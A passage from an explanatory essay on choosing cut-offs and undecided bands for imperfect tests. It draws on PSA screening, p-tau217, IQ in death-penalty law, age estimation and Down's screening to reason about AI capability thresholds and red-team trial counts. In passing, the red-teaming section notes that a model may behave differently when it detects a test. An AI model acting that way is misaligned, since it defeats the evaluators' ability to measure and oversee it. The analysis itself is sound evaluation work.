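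*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applies the method to 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy after a blood test. About a quarter of them had cancer. Choosing whom to biopsy with a statistical model that combined several measurements did better than giving every man a biopsy once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than giving none up to about 90%. The researchers thought that most men's thresholds would be between 10% and 40%, meaning that these men would consider a missed cancer 1.5 to 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Within that range, doctors could recommend the model without asking each man for his exact threshold.

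A decision curve can still make a bad test look good. Vickers and colleagues note that a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have the disease, will typically reach an area under the ROC curve of about 0.70 on the data used to build it, but would do no better than chance on new patients. They therefore recommend correcting the curve by testing the model on cases not used to build it.

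### A weak marker in medicine

Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. In the late 1980s many adopted a cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre. Men below the cut-off rarely had biopsies, so for years nobody knew how many cancers it missed.

A trial of a cancer-prevention drug provided the missing data, because its organisers recommended a biopsy at the end to every man not already diagnosed with cancer. Thompson, Ankerst and colleagues (2005), in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen*, analysed the men who had taken a placebo, all of whom had started with a PSA of 3 or less. Of the 5,587 who had at least one biopsy, 1,225 (22%) had cancer.

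| PSA cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

A PSA cut-off of 4.1 misses four cancers in five, while a cut-off of 1.1 catches most of them but would lead to biopsies for 61% of the men without cancer. Thompson and colleagues concluded that no cut-off has both high sensitivity and high specificity, and that the risk of cancer rises continuously with PSA. The area under the ROC curve was 0.678. If PSA followed bell curves of equal width in men with and without cancer, the two means would be about 0.65 standard deviations apart, a third of the separation in the invented population.

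No cut-off makes this a good test, but weighing the two errors against each other can still identify the least bad one. Among the 5,587 men, lowering the cut-off from 2.1 to 1.1 would find about 377 more cancers and lead to about 1,466 more biopsies of men without cancer, or roughly four for each extra cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy once his risk reaches 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so he should be almost indifferent between the two cut-offs. A man who minds biopsies more should prefer 2.1.

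Changing the target condition helps more. For the most aggressive cancers, the area under the curve was 0.827. That estimate is based on only 57 cases, but it suggests that PSA detects dangerous cancers better than it detects cancer of any kind, and many prostate cancers never cause harm.

The error rates also depend heavily on who takes the test and how researchers check the results. In Finland's screening trial, a cut-off of 4 seemed to have 86.3% sensitivity and 94.4% specificity, according to the uncorrected figures in *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test*. But for men with low readings, those figures include only cancers diagnosed before the next round of screening. In patients who already had symptoms, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate-specific antigen* found 93% sensitivity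 and 20% specificity at the same cut-off, almost the reverse of what Thompson and colleagues found at 4.1.

AI evaluators could repeat both mistakes. If they closely examine only the models above a line, they will overestimate the line's sensitivity, because they will miss most of the hazardous models below it. Error rates measured on one kind of model may also be badly wrong for another, in which case the cost rule will produce a precise cut-off from the wrong error rates.

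### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a treatment threshold is a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

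A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the harm that may result. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because people ultimately care about harm. A developer could apply a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and adding safeguards if the estimate is too high. It could also start from the acceptable risk and work out what level of ability would push the risk above it.

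Suppose a government decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts think that 50 groups try each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The limit then allows each group's chance to rise by 2 in 100,000, to 3 in 100,000. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to triple a group's chance of success, and evaluators need a test that shows when a model has it. These numbers are invented, and real analysts would have to guess most of theirs.

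Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when they decide what to release, and use risk thresholds to inform those capability thresholds without fully determining them. They argue that risk thresholds can help companies spend their safety budgets more consistently, and can make it harder for them to decide what is acceptable only after seeing the results. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk.

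A risk threshold differs somewhat from a cost ratio because it limits harm regardless of how many false alarms that takes. In the invented population, a rule that at most one of the 50 hazardous models may pass would put the cut-off at about 49.5 and flag 495 harmless models. That cut-off is the best choice only if a miss is about 156 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who finds 495 false alarms excessive is assuming a lower ratio, which is a reason to argue for a looser limit.

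### How many clean results are enough

Developers often support a model's release by reporting that testers tried and failed to get harmful answers from it. With the cost rule, they can work out how many failed attempts would justify the release. Kaur (2026) did this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which each trial is one prompt and the result is either harmful or not.

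Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers at a rate p, or it is acceptable and does so at half that rate. If n trials all come back clean, the likelihood ratio in favour of "unsafe" is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the odds are even before testing. The developer should then release the model only if clean results reduce the odds that it is unsafe to 1 in 100. This takes 915 clean trials if the harm rate to be ruled out is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean run on a suite of 520 prompts would only reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 43%.

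The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 5% of models were unsafe, as in the invented population, about 330 clean trials would be enough at a harm rate of 1%, and about 33,200 at 0.01%. The required numbers would roughly halve if "acceptable" meant no harmful answers at all, instead of half the unsafe rate.

The calculation assumes the trials are roughly independent, which is doubtful for most test suites because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction, multiplying the required number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 915 prompts become about 1,740 and 92,097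 become about 175,000. The correction is approximate, but ignoring it makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

Better testers can reduce the number of trials needed far more than extra prompts can. As an illustration, if an expert team would get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, three independent campaigns without a harmful answer would meet the same standard. If the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, it would take 12. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers adapt each prompt to the previous answer. A developer can only know the 90% figure by trying the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a result.

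Even 92,097 independent clean trials measure the model's behaviour only on that kind of prompt. The true harm rate could be much higher if real users ask different questions, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### When the costs are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Doctors can count cancers and follow up patients, but there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate, and the damage from one could range from a few deaths to millions. Some people also object to weighing the two kinds of error against each other at all. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that multiplying one kind of error by a factor means assuming that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial.

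Supporters of cost-based lines reply that a fixed line doesn't avoid the guess. Smits makes this point about medical tests: any cut-off that someone uses is optimal for some cost ratio. (This holds as long as higher scores always mean higher odds of the condition.) The ratio follows from running the rule backwards. At a cut-off of 60, the likelihood ratio is 1, so

1 = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × 19

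and a miss must be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who chose 60 because it is a round number, or because it is halfway between the two averages, has acted as if this were true. A cut-off of 53.6 implies a ratio of about 68, and 66.4 implies about 5.

The implied ratio also changes when the base rate does. If the share of hazardous models fell from 5% to 1%, a line that stayed at 60 would imply a ratio of 99. The regulator would be acting as if a miss had become five times as bad, although only the share of hazardous models had changed.

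Showing that a cut-off of 60 implies a cost ratio of 19 doesn't show that 19 is wrong, or settle which cut-off to choose. The formula also leaves out advantages of a published line, such as advance notice and less room for officials to adjust the costs until they get the answer they want. But a regulator can keep a fixed line and still publish the base rate and cost ratio behind it, so that critics can dispute those numbers directly.

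The best cut-off also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but the developer would suffer only a fiftieth of the damage. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so its preferred cut-off is 71.3 instead of 51.7, and more than half of the hazardous models would pass. The developer could apply the cost rule correctly and still choose a cut-off that is far too high for everyone else.

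A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often good enough. Smits argues that a decision-maker may only need to know which error is more important to avoid. In the invented population, getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two moves the line by only 3.5 points, about the standard error of a 200-question test. But for catastrophes, reasonable people may disagree by a factor of 100. A ratio of 20 puts the line at 59.7, while a ratio of 2,000 puts it at 36.7, where the rule flags about 860 of the 950 harmless models. Someone who believes the higher figure has little use for this test at any cut-off and should ask for a better one.

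## The case for leaving an undecided band

A better test usually costs more, so a regulator may not be able to give it to all 1,000 models. Supporters of an undecided band would give it only to models whose first score leaves doubt. They use two cut-offs. A model below the lower one passes, a model above the upper one is flagged, and a model in between gets more testing before anyone decides whether to flag it.

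In the invented population, a lower cut-off of 53.6 lets 5% of the hazardous models pass, and an upper cut-off of 66.4 flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 31% of all models fall between the two.

| Score | Hazardous models (of 50) | Harmless models (of 950) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 53.6 | about 3 | about 609 | Pass |
| 53.6 to 66.4 | about 15 | about 293 | More testing |
| Above 66.4 | about 32 | about 48 | Flag |

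About 5% of the models in the band are hazardous, the same share as in the whole population, so the regulator has learned almost nothing about them from the test. A single cut-off at 60 would still pass some of them and flag the rest.

Suppose the models in the band take the second test from the earlier filter example, which has 95% sensitivity and specificity. It would catch nearly all of the 15 hazardous models and wrongly flag about 15 harmless ones. Over both tests, about 3 hazardous models would pass and 63 harmless ones would be flagged, compared with 8 and 151 for a single cut-off at 60. This would take just over 300 extra tests.

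Because hazardous models are rare, 48 of the 80 models above the upper cut-off are harmless. Giving those 80 the second test as well would cut the number of harmless models flagged from 63 to 17, though one or two more hazardous models would go unflagged.

### How wide the band has to be

The size of the band depends on how far apart the groups are. For two bell curves of equal width, with a limit of 5% on each error,

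undecided share = 0.95 − Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves 5% of a bell curve beyond it. The undecided share is 69% when the separation is 1, 31% when it is 2, and 4% when it is 3. Above about 3.3, one cut-off can meet both limits and there is no need for a band.

If PSA, the blood marker for prostate cancer, followed such curves, its separation of about 0.65 would leave 79% of men undecided. Supporters of a band count this as an advantage because so large an undecided group makes the marker's weakness obvious, while a single cut-off gives everyone a verdict however weak the marker is.

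### Two cut-offs for Alzheimer's disease

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain. Doctors can detect it with a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer, or by testing spinal fluid drawn from the lower back. Both are expensive, and many clinics offer neither. This has become more pressing because doctors have to confirm that patients have amyloid before prescribing new drugs that clear it. A blood test for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau, would be much easier to offer, but results for people with and without amyloid overlap more on the blood test than on spinal-fluid tests.

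*Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers choose the two cut-offs that bound an undecided band. They start with people whose amyloid status they know from scans. They then pick, for example, a low value that 95% of people with amyloid exceed and a high value that only 5% of people without amyloid exceed. Stricter limits mean fewer errors but a wider band. In one study it cites, the band held between 13.5% and 41% of participants, depending on how strict the limits were.

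*The Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis and Plasma Phospho-Tau217 (ADAPT) study stage 1* (Keshavan, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in patients with symptoms. It reported cut-offs of 0.153 and 0.422 picograms per millilitre for Lumipulse, a commercial version of the test, with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The cut-offs left 19.4% of patients undecided in the group whose amyloid status came from spinal fluid, and 34.2% in the group whose status came from scans.

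The area under the ROC curve was 0.947. Two equal bell curves with that area would have a separation of about 2.3, and the formula above would then put 21% of patients in the band. The 19.4% is therefore roughly what this much overlap should produce. The 34.2% is less precise because it comes from only 76 patients, compared with 257 for spinal fluid, but the gap between the two percentages is probably too large to be due to chance alone. A clinic that planned its scanning capacity around the lower percentage could have far too little.

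*Analytical and clinical validation of a high accuracy fully automated digital immunoassay* (2025) describes another p-tau217 test, run on the Simoa analyser. In samples from 873 people with symptoms, its sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy were all above 90%, but these figures exclude the 30.9% of samples that fell between the cut-offs. If accuracy on the rest was 90%, only about 62% of all the people tested got a correct result. Almost any useful test could reach 90% accuracy with a wide enough undecided band, so the accuracy means little unless the undecided share is reported with it.

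For that reason, expert recommendations also cap undecided results at 15–20%. Lumipulse met this limit in the spinal-fluid group but not in the scan group, and the Simoa test far exceeded it.

Patients in the band can have a scan or a spinal-fluid test, but Hazan and colleagues point out that both are burdensome. A scan requires lying still for a long time and involves some exposure to radiation. Drawing spinal fluid can cause headaches and is unsafe for people with certain bleeding disorders. If there aren't enough scanners or staff, patients may wait a long time for a diagnosis. Doctors could instead repeat the blood test later, though nobody yet knows how long to wait. Another option is to give the new drugs only to patients above the upper cut-off.

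The follow-up tests have cut-offs too. Hazan and colleagues report that studies have set the cut-off for a positive scan anywhere from 13.5 to 24 on the standard scale for amyloid. A doctor who refers a patient in the undecided band for a scan is therefore still relying on a single cut-off, although on a marker that separates the groups better.

### A strict line for IQ scores

American courts have faced the same problem in death-penalty cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, but it let the states decide how to identify them. Doctors look for low intellectual functioning, difficulty with everyday skills ("adaptive functioning"), and signs of both before adulthood. IQ tests measure intellectual functioning. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation is about 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below average.

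Florida's courts didn't let prisoners present other evidence of intellectual disability unless they had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the case of Freddie Lee Hall, whose nine scores over 40 years ranged from 60 to 80. The sentencing court had excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left 71 as his lowest.

The Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four. The majority objected that Florida treated the score as final when experts would also look at other evidence, and that the state ignored the test's standard error of measurement. That error is about 2.5 points, so a person who scores 71 probably has a long-run score between 66 and 76. The Court held that a prisoner whose score falls within the margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, including evidence of how he copes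 with daily life.

This creates an undecided band, but the score alone can settle a case only above it. A prisoner who scores 73 can present other evidence, and one who scores far above 75 may lose on the score alone. A prisoner who scores 65 still has to prove the other two parts of the definition. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74, because the lower end of its range fell below 70.

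The margin of error in *Hall* reflects noise, while the p-tau217 band is mainly a response to overlap. The difference affects what further evidence is useful. More IQ tests can bring an estimate closer to a person's long-run score. A patient whose p-tau217 really is at an intermediate level will probably get another intermediate result, so the doctor needs a different test.

### Five scores and no rule for combining them

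*Hall* didn't explain what courts should do when a prisoner has several scores near the line. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for murder, had IQ scores of 72, 74, 75, 74 and 78. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires an IQ of 70 or below. None of his scores was that low, but the margins of error around some of them reached 70.

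The federal trial court called it a close case, looked at evidence of Smith's everyday functioning, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court took the case to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without answering, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The vote was five to four, according to the *Hamm v. Smith* page in the online archive Oyez.

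Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote a concurrence defending the dismissal. She noted that both sides accepted the Constitution doesn't prescribe one formula. Alabama hadn't asked the trial court to combine the scores by any particular method, and none of the three experts had done so. She also defended the trial court for considering all the scores, their margins of error and the other evidence together. In her view, since intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", this is how clinicians work and what *Hall* requires.

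Justice Alito wrote the principal dissent, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined its call for clearer rules. Alito listed three acceptable ways to combine scores. An expert can calculate a composite score, which is usually more precise than any single test. If the information needed for a composite is missing, a court can take the median, provided the 95% ranges of all the scores overlap. An expert can also judge where the scores cluster. If a reasonable method puts the prisoner's IQ above 70, the court may reject his claim on that ground alone. Alito argued that without such rules, these cases become battles of experts in which a prisoner's life depends on whom the judge believes.

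Only Thomas joined the part of Alito's dissent that attacks the lower courts' reasoning. In an earlier ruling, which the Supreme Court had set aside, the appeals court had relied on 69, the bottom of the range around Smith's lowest score. Alito called this unsound because a person's long-run score is more likely to be near the middle of such a range than at its edge. Under that approach, he argued, a hypothetical defendant with 11 scores from the 80s to 100 and one score of 71 would still meet the IQ requirement.

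He is right about that rule, and the problem grows with the number of tests. Suppose a man's long-run score is 77 and each test has a standard error of 2.5. His range extends two standard errors below his score, so it reaches 70 whenever he scores 75 or less. He has a 21% chance of doing that on a single test, and about a 70% chance of doing it at least once in five tests. Under this rule, more testing mainly gives the man more chances to qualify, when it should make the decision more reliable.

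Combining the scores is difficult, though, because the margin of error depends on how independent the tests' errors are. Smith's average was 74.6. If each test has a standard error of 3 and the errors are unrelated, the average has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3. An interval of two standard errors either way runs from 71.9 to 77.3, which excludes 70. But if half of the error variance is common to all five tests, the standard error is √(4.5 + 4.5/5), or about 2.3, and the interval widens to about 70 to 79. *Hall* had already warned that a flawed test, or one that examiners repeatedly give badly, can produce similar wrong scores each time.

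Experts also disagree about whether scores tend to be too high or too low. Alito cited psychologists who give more weight to high scores, because anxiety, poor sleep or lack of effort can lower a score while little can raise it. Sotomayor cited a professional association's argument that when several scores are all far below 100, the true score may be lower still because of regression to the mean. In the usual statistical model, regression to the mean implies the opposite, a true score slightly closer to 100. But a composite of several low scores is somewhat further from 100 than their average, so the association's conclusion has some basis.

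Nobody had put these calculations to the trial court, which is a good reason for the Supreme Court not to choose between methods in this case and for experts to make the calculations in the next one. Even a precise IQ wouldn't settle the deeper disagreement about whom the law protects. A reliable estimate of 74 should end the case if the law protects people with an IQ of 70 or below who also struggle with daily life, but not if it protects people whose overall functioning is that of someone with a lower IQ.

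### Buffer ages in facial age estimation

Shops and websites use a similar band when they estimate a customer's age from a photograph. Regula, which develops such software, describes the usual method. If the legal age is 18, the seller sets a higher "challenge age", often 25. A customer whose estimated age is 25 or more passes. Anyone with a lower estimate needs a second check, such as an identity document or a human reviewer, so the software never turns anyone away by itself.

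To see why sellers use a buffer, suppose the software is right on average but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who go straight through | 30-year-olds who need a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 22 | 11% | 2% |
| 25 | 2% | 11% |
| 28 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 31 | 0.02% | 60% |

Without a buffer, the software would approve two in five 17-year-olds. Raising the challenge age to 25 stops nearly all of them, but it sends one in nine 30-year-olds to a second check, along with most customers in their early twenties.

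NIST (2026) measures these errors for software that companies submit. At each challenge age, it reports the share of minors whose estimated age is high enough to go straight through. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the lowest rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, give or take 1 percentage point, for software from Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Biometric Update reported rates from 4.7% to 35.3% in NIST's first round, two years earlier.

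At 1.7%, about one minor in 60 would get through without a second check. The rate in a shop or on a phone could be quite different, since NIST's photographs come from visa applications, immigration interviews, border crossings and police records. In the May update, software from Entrust also made errors in the other direction, giving 6% of women and 12.8% of men in the test an estimate too low to pass. These were among the best results so far.

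*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the NIST report on this software (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), includes separate measures of "ineffectiveness" and "inconvenience". Separate measures are sensible because a seller can always make the check more effective by inconveniencing more adults. Such a wide buffer is tolerable because the second check is usually quick and easy for an adult with an identity card, but a challenge age of 25 may effectively bar an adult without one from buying.

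### When more evidence is worth its cost

The right width for a band depends on what the second test costs. Let p again be the probability that a model is hazardous, and suppose the second test is always right. It is then the cheapest choice if it costs less than the expected cost of either immediate verdict, a pass or a flag, which is true when

cost of test / cost of a miss < p < 1 − cost of test / cost of a false alarm

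The two ends of this range are the edges of the band. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for testing patients follow the same logic, with allowances for tests that are harmful or sometimes wrong. In the invented population, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives these bands:

| Cost of a second test, in false alarms | Undecided band | Models referred | Total cost, in false alarms |
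|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.3 to 85.7 | about 587 | about 74 |
| 0.5 | 56.4 to 74.7 | about 271 | about 229 |
| 0.95 or more | None (single line at 59.7) | 0 | about 309 |

A cheap second test justifies a very wide undecided band. The band narrows as the test gets more expensive, and once the test costs about as much as a false alarm, the best rule is the single cut-off from the cost-based approach. The cheapest test cuts the total cost by three quarters, far more than a regulator could save by adjusting a single cut-off.

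These edges are far from 53.6 and 66.4, which came from a 5% limit on each error. That pair minimizes expected loss only if a miss is about 58 times as bad as a false alarm and a second test is 84% as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who adopts 5% limits because they are customary accepts those values without discussing them, just as one who picks a single cut-off accepts a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

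Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, used existing scientific data to test the idea of gathering more evidence. One example uses JARVIS, a database of materials. The first marker was a prediction of how much energy it takes to form a material, but the decision depended on the band gap, which affects how the material conducts electricity. Deciding every case from the first marker gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. They then used the marker for only the clearest 2.5% of cases and looked up the band gap for the rest, which cut the error rate to 0.13%.

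The break-even price of an extra measurement, as a share of the cost of a wrong decision, is the number of errors avoided divided by the number of extra measurements. For JARVIS it was 20.7%, so a measurement that cost less than that was worth buying. For Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, it was only 1.18%. The first marker in Tox21 was wrong in 1.19% of cases, so most of the extra tests confirmed what the researchers would have decided anyway.

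The result supports the case for a band, but it is a limited guide to AI releases. In both examples the rule referred over 97% of cases, so the first marker hardly helped. The second measurement also gave the answer directly, whereas evaluators who suspect that a model could help someone build a weapon have no equivalent measurement. If the second test is often wrong, it is less useful and the band should be narrower.

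### Moving the dispute to the edges

Critics say the band replaces one arbitrary line with two. A model that scores 53.5 passes while one that scores 53.7 faces more tests, though the difference could easily be noise. Someone also has to choose the edges. *Hall* didn't specify how confident a court has to be, as Alito pointed out in *Hamm*, and the choice can decide a case. With a standard error of 2.5, the 68% range around a score of 73 is 70.5 to 75.5, which excludes 70, but the 95% range is 68 to 78, which includes it. Hall himself didn't challenge states that used a strict line at 75.

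The critics are right that an undecided band moves the dispute to its edges, but less is usually at stake there. A small change in score at an edge can decide whether a model gets a verdict or more testing, rather than reversing the verdict as it would at a single line. On a 200-question test, a model with a long-run score of 58 would cross a single line at 60 in about three runs out of ten. With a band from 53.6 to 66.4, it would land in the band in almost nine runs out of ten, and above the upper edge in fewer than one in a hundred.

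That advantage disappears if the developer can rerun the test until the model passes. The same model would score below 53.6 in about 10% of runs, so its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is over 40%. The rule therefore has to specify in advance how many runs count and how evaluators will combine the scores. The Supreme Court left this question open for IQ scores.

The advantage also depends on what happens to people or models in the band. If only patients above the upper p-tau217 cut-off can get a drug, and the rest can't get a scan, the upper cut-off is in effect the only one. The same is true for models if regulators let every undecided model go on sale and never test it again. If they hold back every undecided model indefinitely, the lower cut-off is in effect the only one.

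### Who has to prove what

A band therefore needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof inside it. In the death-penalty cases, the prisoner bears it, and Sotomayor and Alito agreed on this although they disagreed about what evidence he could use. A prisoner whose score falls in the band gets a hearing, where he still has to show that he is more likely than not disabled. In age checks, the customer bears the burden and has to produce a document. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer bears it once a model passes the compute threshold, and the extra duties apply while the dispute continues.

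An AI model awaiting a second test can be held back or released in the meantime. In the invented population, a model in the band from 53.6 to 66.4 has a 5% chance of being hazardous. Holding it back for a month is therefore better if a month's use of a hazardous model would do more than 19 times as much harm as a month's delay to a harmless one. A difference that large is plausible for a model that might help with a serious attack.

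The practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows the model best and can pay for more tests. A developer that restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has already accepted that burden. But developers can meet it only if evaluators have said what evidence would be enough, and the developers of the 293 harmless models in the band would have to meet it too. A deadline for the evaluators would limit the delay for those models, provided the rule also specifies what happens if the evidence is still unclear when the deadline passes.

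## The case for several indicators

More evidence about a model in the undecided band helps only if the new test detects something the first one missed. People who favour several indicators would collect that evidence for every model from the start. They see overlap mainly as a sign that the single score is too weak, and they would rather add information than argue about where to set the cut-off.

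### What a second marker adds

In the invented population, the test separates hazardous models from harmless ones by a d′ of 2. Suppose evaluators add a second, weaker test with a d′ of 1.5. If scores on the two tests are unrelated within each group, the best weighted sum of them has a separation of

d′ = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5

A cut-off halfway between the groups would then miss about 5 hazardous models and flag about 100 harmless ones, compared with 8 and 151 for the first test alone.

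Scores on AI tests are rarely unrelated, though. A harmless model that does unusually well on biology questions will probably also do well on chemistry questions, because both draw on general ability. If r is the correlation between the two tests within each group (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always move together), the separation is

d′ = √( (d₁² + d₂² − 2 × r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²) )

With a correlation of 0.6, this comes to only about 2.03. The halfway cut-off would still miss nearly 8 hazardous models and flag about 147 harmless ones, so the second test spares four developers a false flag. With a correlation of 0.75, the second test adds nothing.

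Even the gain to 2.03 depends on choosing the right weights. With each score measured in standard deviations, the first test should count almost four times as much as the second. An evaluator who averaged the two would get a separation of 1.96, which is lower than the first test gives alone.

Adding similar tests doesn't help much either. If every test has a d′ of 2 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, four tests together reach a d′ of 2.39, and adding more can't raise it above 2.58. Combining the first test with a single weaker one that is uncorrelated with it gives 2.5, which is more than adding three tests that are as good as the first but correlated with it.

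### Flag if either, flag if both

A regulator that doesn't want to weigh scores could give each test its own cut-off and flag models that exceed either cut-off, or only those that exceed both. The table compares these rules for two unrelated tests that each have a sensitivity and specificity of 84%.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hazardous models flagged (of 50) | Harmless models flagged (of 950) | Positive predictive value |
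|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 84% | 84% | about 42 | about 151 | 22% |
| Flag if either | 97.5% | 71% | about 49 | about 278 | 15% |
| Flag if both | 71% | 97.5% | about 35 | about 24 | 60% |
| Weighted sum, halfway cut-off | 92% | 92% | about 46 | about 75 | 38% |

An "either" rule suits a regulator who mainly fears misses, and a "both" rule suits one who mainly fears false alarms. The two-stage filter described earlier is a "both" rule because it flags only models that fail both tests.

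The weighted sum does better than each simple rule at what that rule does best. If the regulator lowers the cut-off on the sum until it also catches 97.5% of hazardous models, it flags about 182 harmless ones instead of 278. The simple rules discard information because they record only whether a model crossed each cut-off, not by how much. Their advantage is that a developer can see at once which test its model failed.

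### Prenatal screening for Down's syndrome

Medicine has used weighted sums for decades, with good results. In the early 1980s, doctors chose whom to test for Down's syndrome in pregnancy almost entirely by the mother's age. The test, amniocentesis, uses a needle to draw fluid from around the fetus and carries a small risk of miscarriage. Offering it to the oldest 5% of pregnant women, those aged 36 or over, could find only about 30% of affected pregnancies. In practice, programmes found fewer than 15%, because more than half of these women didn't have the procedure.

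*Maternal serum screening for Down's syndrome in early pregnancy* (Wald, Cuckle and colleagues, 1988) compared stored blood from 77 affected pregnancies and 385 unaffected ones. The hormone hCG was typically twice as high in the affected pregnancies, but the groups overlapped a lot. Wald and colleagues combined hCG with the mother's age and two other substances in her blood, alpha-fetoprotein (AFP) and oestriol. They estimated how many unaffected pregnancies each combination would flag to find 60% of the affected ones.

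| Markers | Unaffected pregnancies flagged |
|---|---|
| Age and AFP | 20% |
| Age and oestriol | 14% |
| Age and hCG | 9.5% |
| Age, oestriol and hCG | 6.0% |
| All four | 4.7% |

Screening with all four markers therefore found twice as many affected pregnancies as screening by age alone, with about the same number of procedures. Each additional marker adds less, partly because the blood markers are correlated.

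Wald and colleagues also explained that each marker can't have its own cut-off because the right cut-off for one depends on the results of the others. For example, a 35-year-old woman with average AFP and low oestriol has a risk of 1 in 2,800 if her hCG is half the usual level, but 1 in 69 if it is double. They solved this by converting all of each woman's results into one estimated risk and treating that risk as the marker. The calculation is the odds rule from the cost-based approach, where the mother's age gives the odds before the test and the blood results give the likelihood ratio.

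Most flags were still wrong because the condition is rare. With a cut-off at a risk of 1 in 250, only about one in 66 flagged pregnancies was affected. Doctors could accept this because a flag led to an offer of amniocentesis, which is far more reliable.

The 1988 figures were estimates from one hospital's samples, but later studies supported them. According to *Biochemical screening for Down syndrome* (2000), 21 large studies of women in actual screening programmes confirmed that three blood markers detect about 67% of affected pregnancies while flagging 5% of the others. A fourth marker raised detection by 7 percentage points. The share flagged can still be much higher in practice than predicted. In *Fetal Down syndrome screening models for developing countries*, screening put 12.9% of 41,924 women in the high-risk group.

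Using three markers also doesn't protect against a mistake in one input that can distort all of them at once. Laboratories compare each blood level with the typical level for that week of pregnancy. If a pregnancy is less advanced than the doctor thinks, hCG looks too high and the other two markers look too low, which is the pattern that suggests Down's syndrome.

Eventually a better single marker overtook the composite. Laboratories can now examine fragments of DNA from the placenta in the mother's blood. *The clinical utility of DNA-based screening for fetal aneuploidy* followed 2,691 women in general care, of whom 16 tested positive for Down's syndrome or one of two rarer conditions. Twelve of the 16 results were right, a positive predictive value of 75%. The sample is small, but that is far higher than one in 66. The composite was the best use of weak markers while nothing better existed,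 and AI evaluators are in roughly that position today.

### From a haematocrit limit to the Biological Passport

Sports testers moved from one marker to several because athletes learned to exploit the cut-offs. Blood doping, by transfusion or with the hormone EPO, gives endurance athletes more red cells to carry oxygen to their muscles. Testers once looked for it with fixed limits, including a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) of 50% for men.

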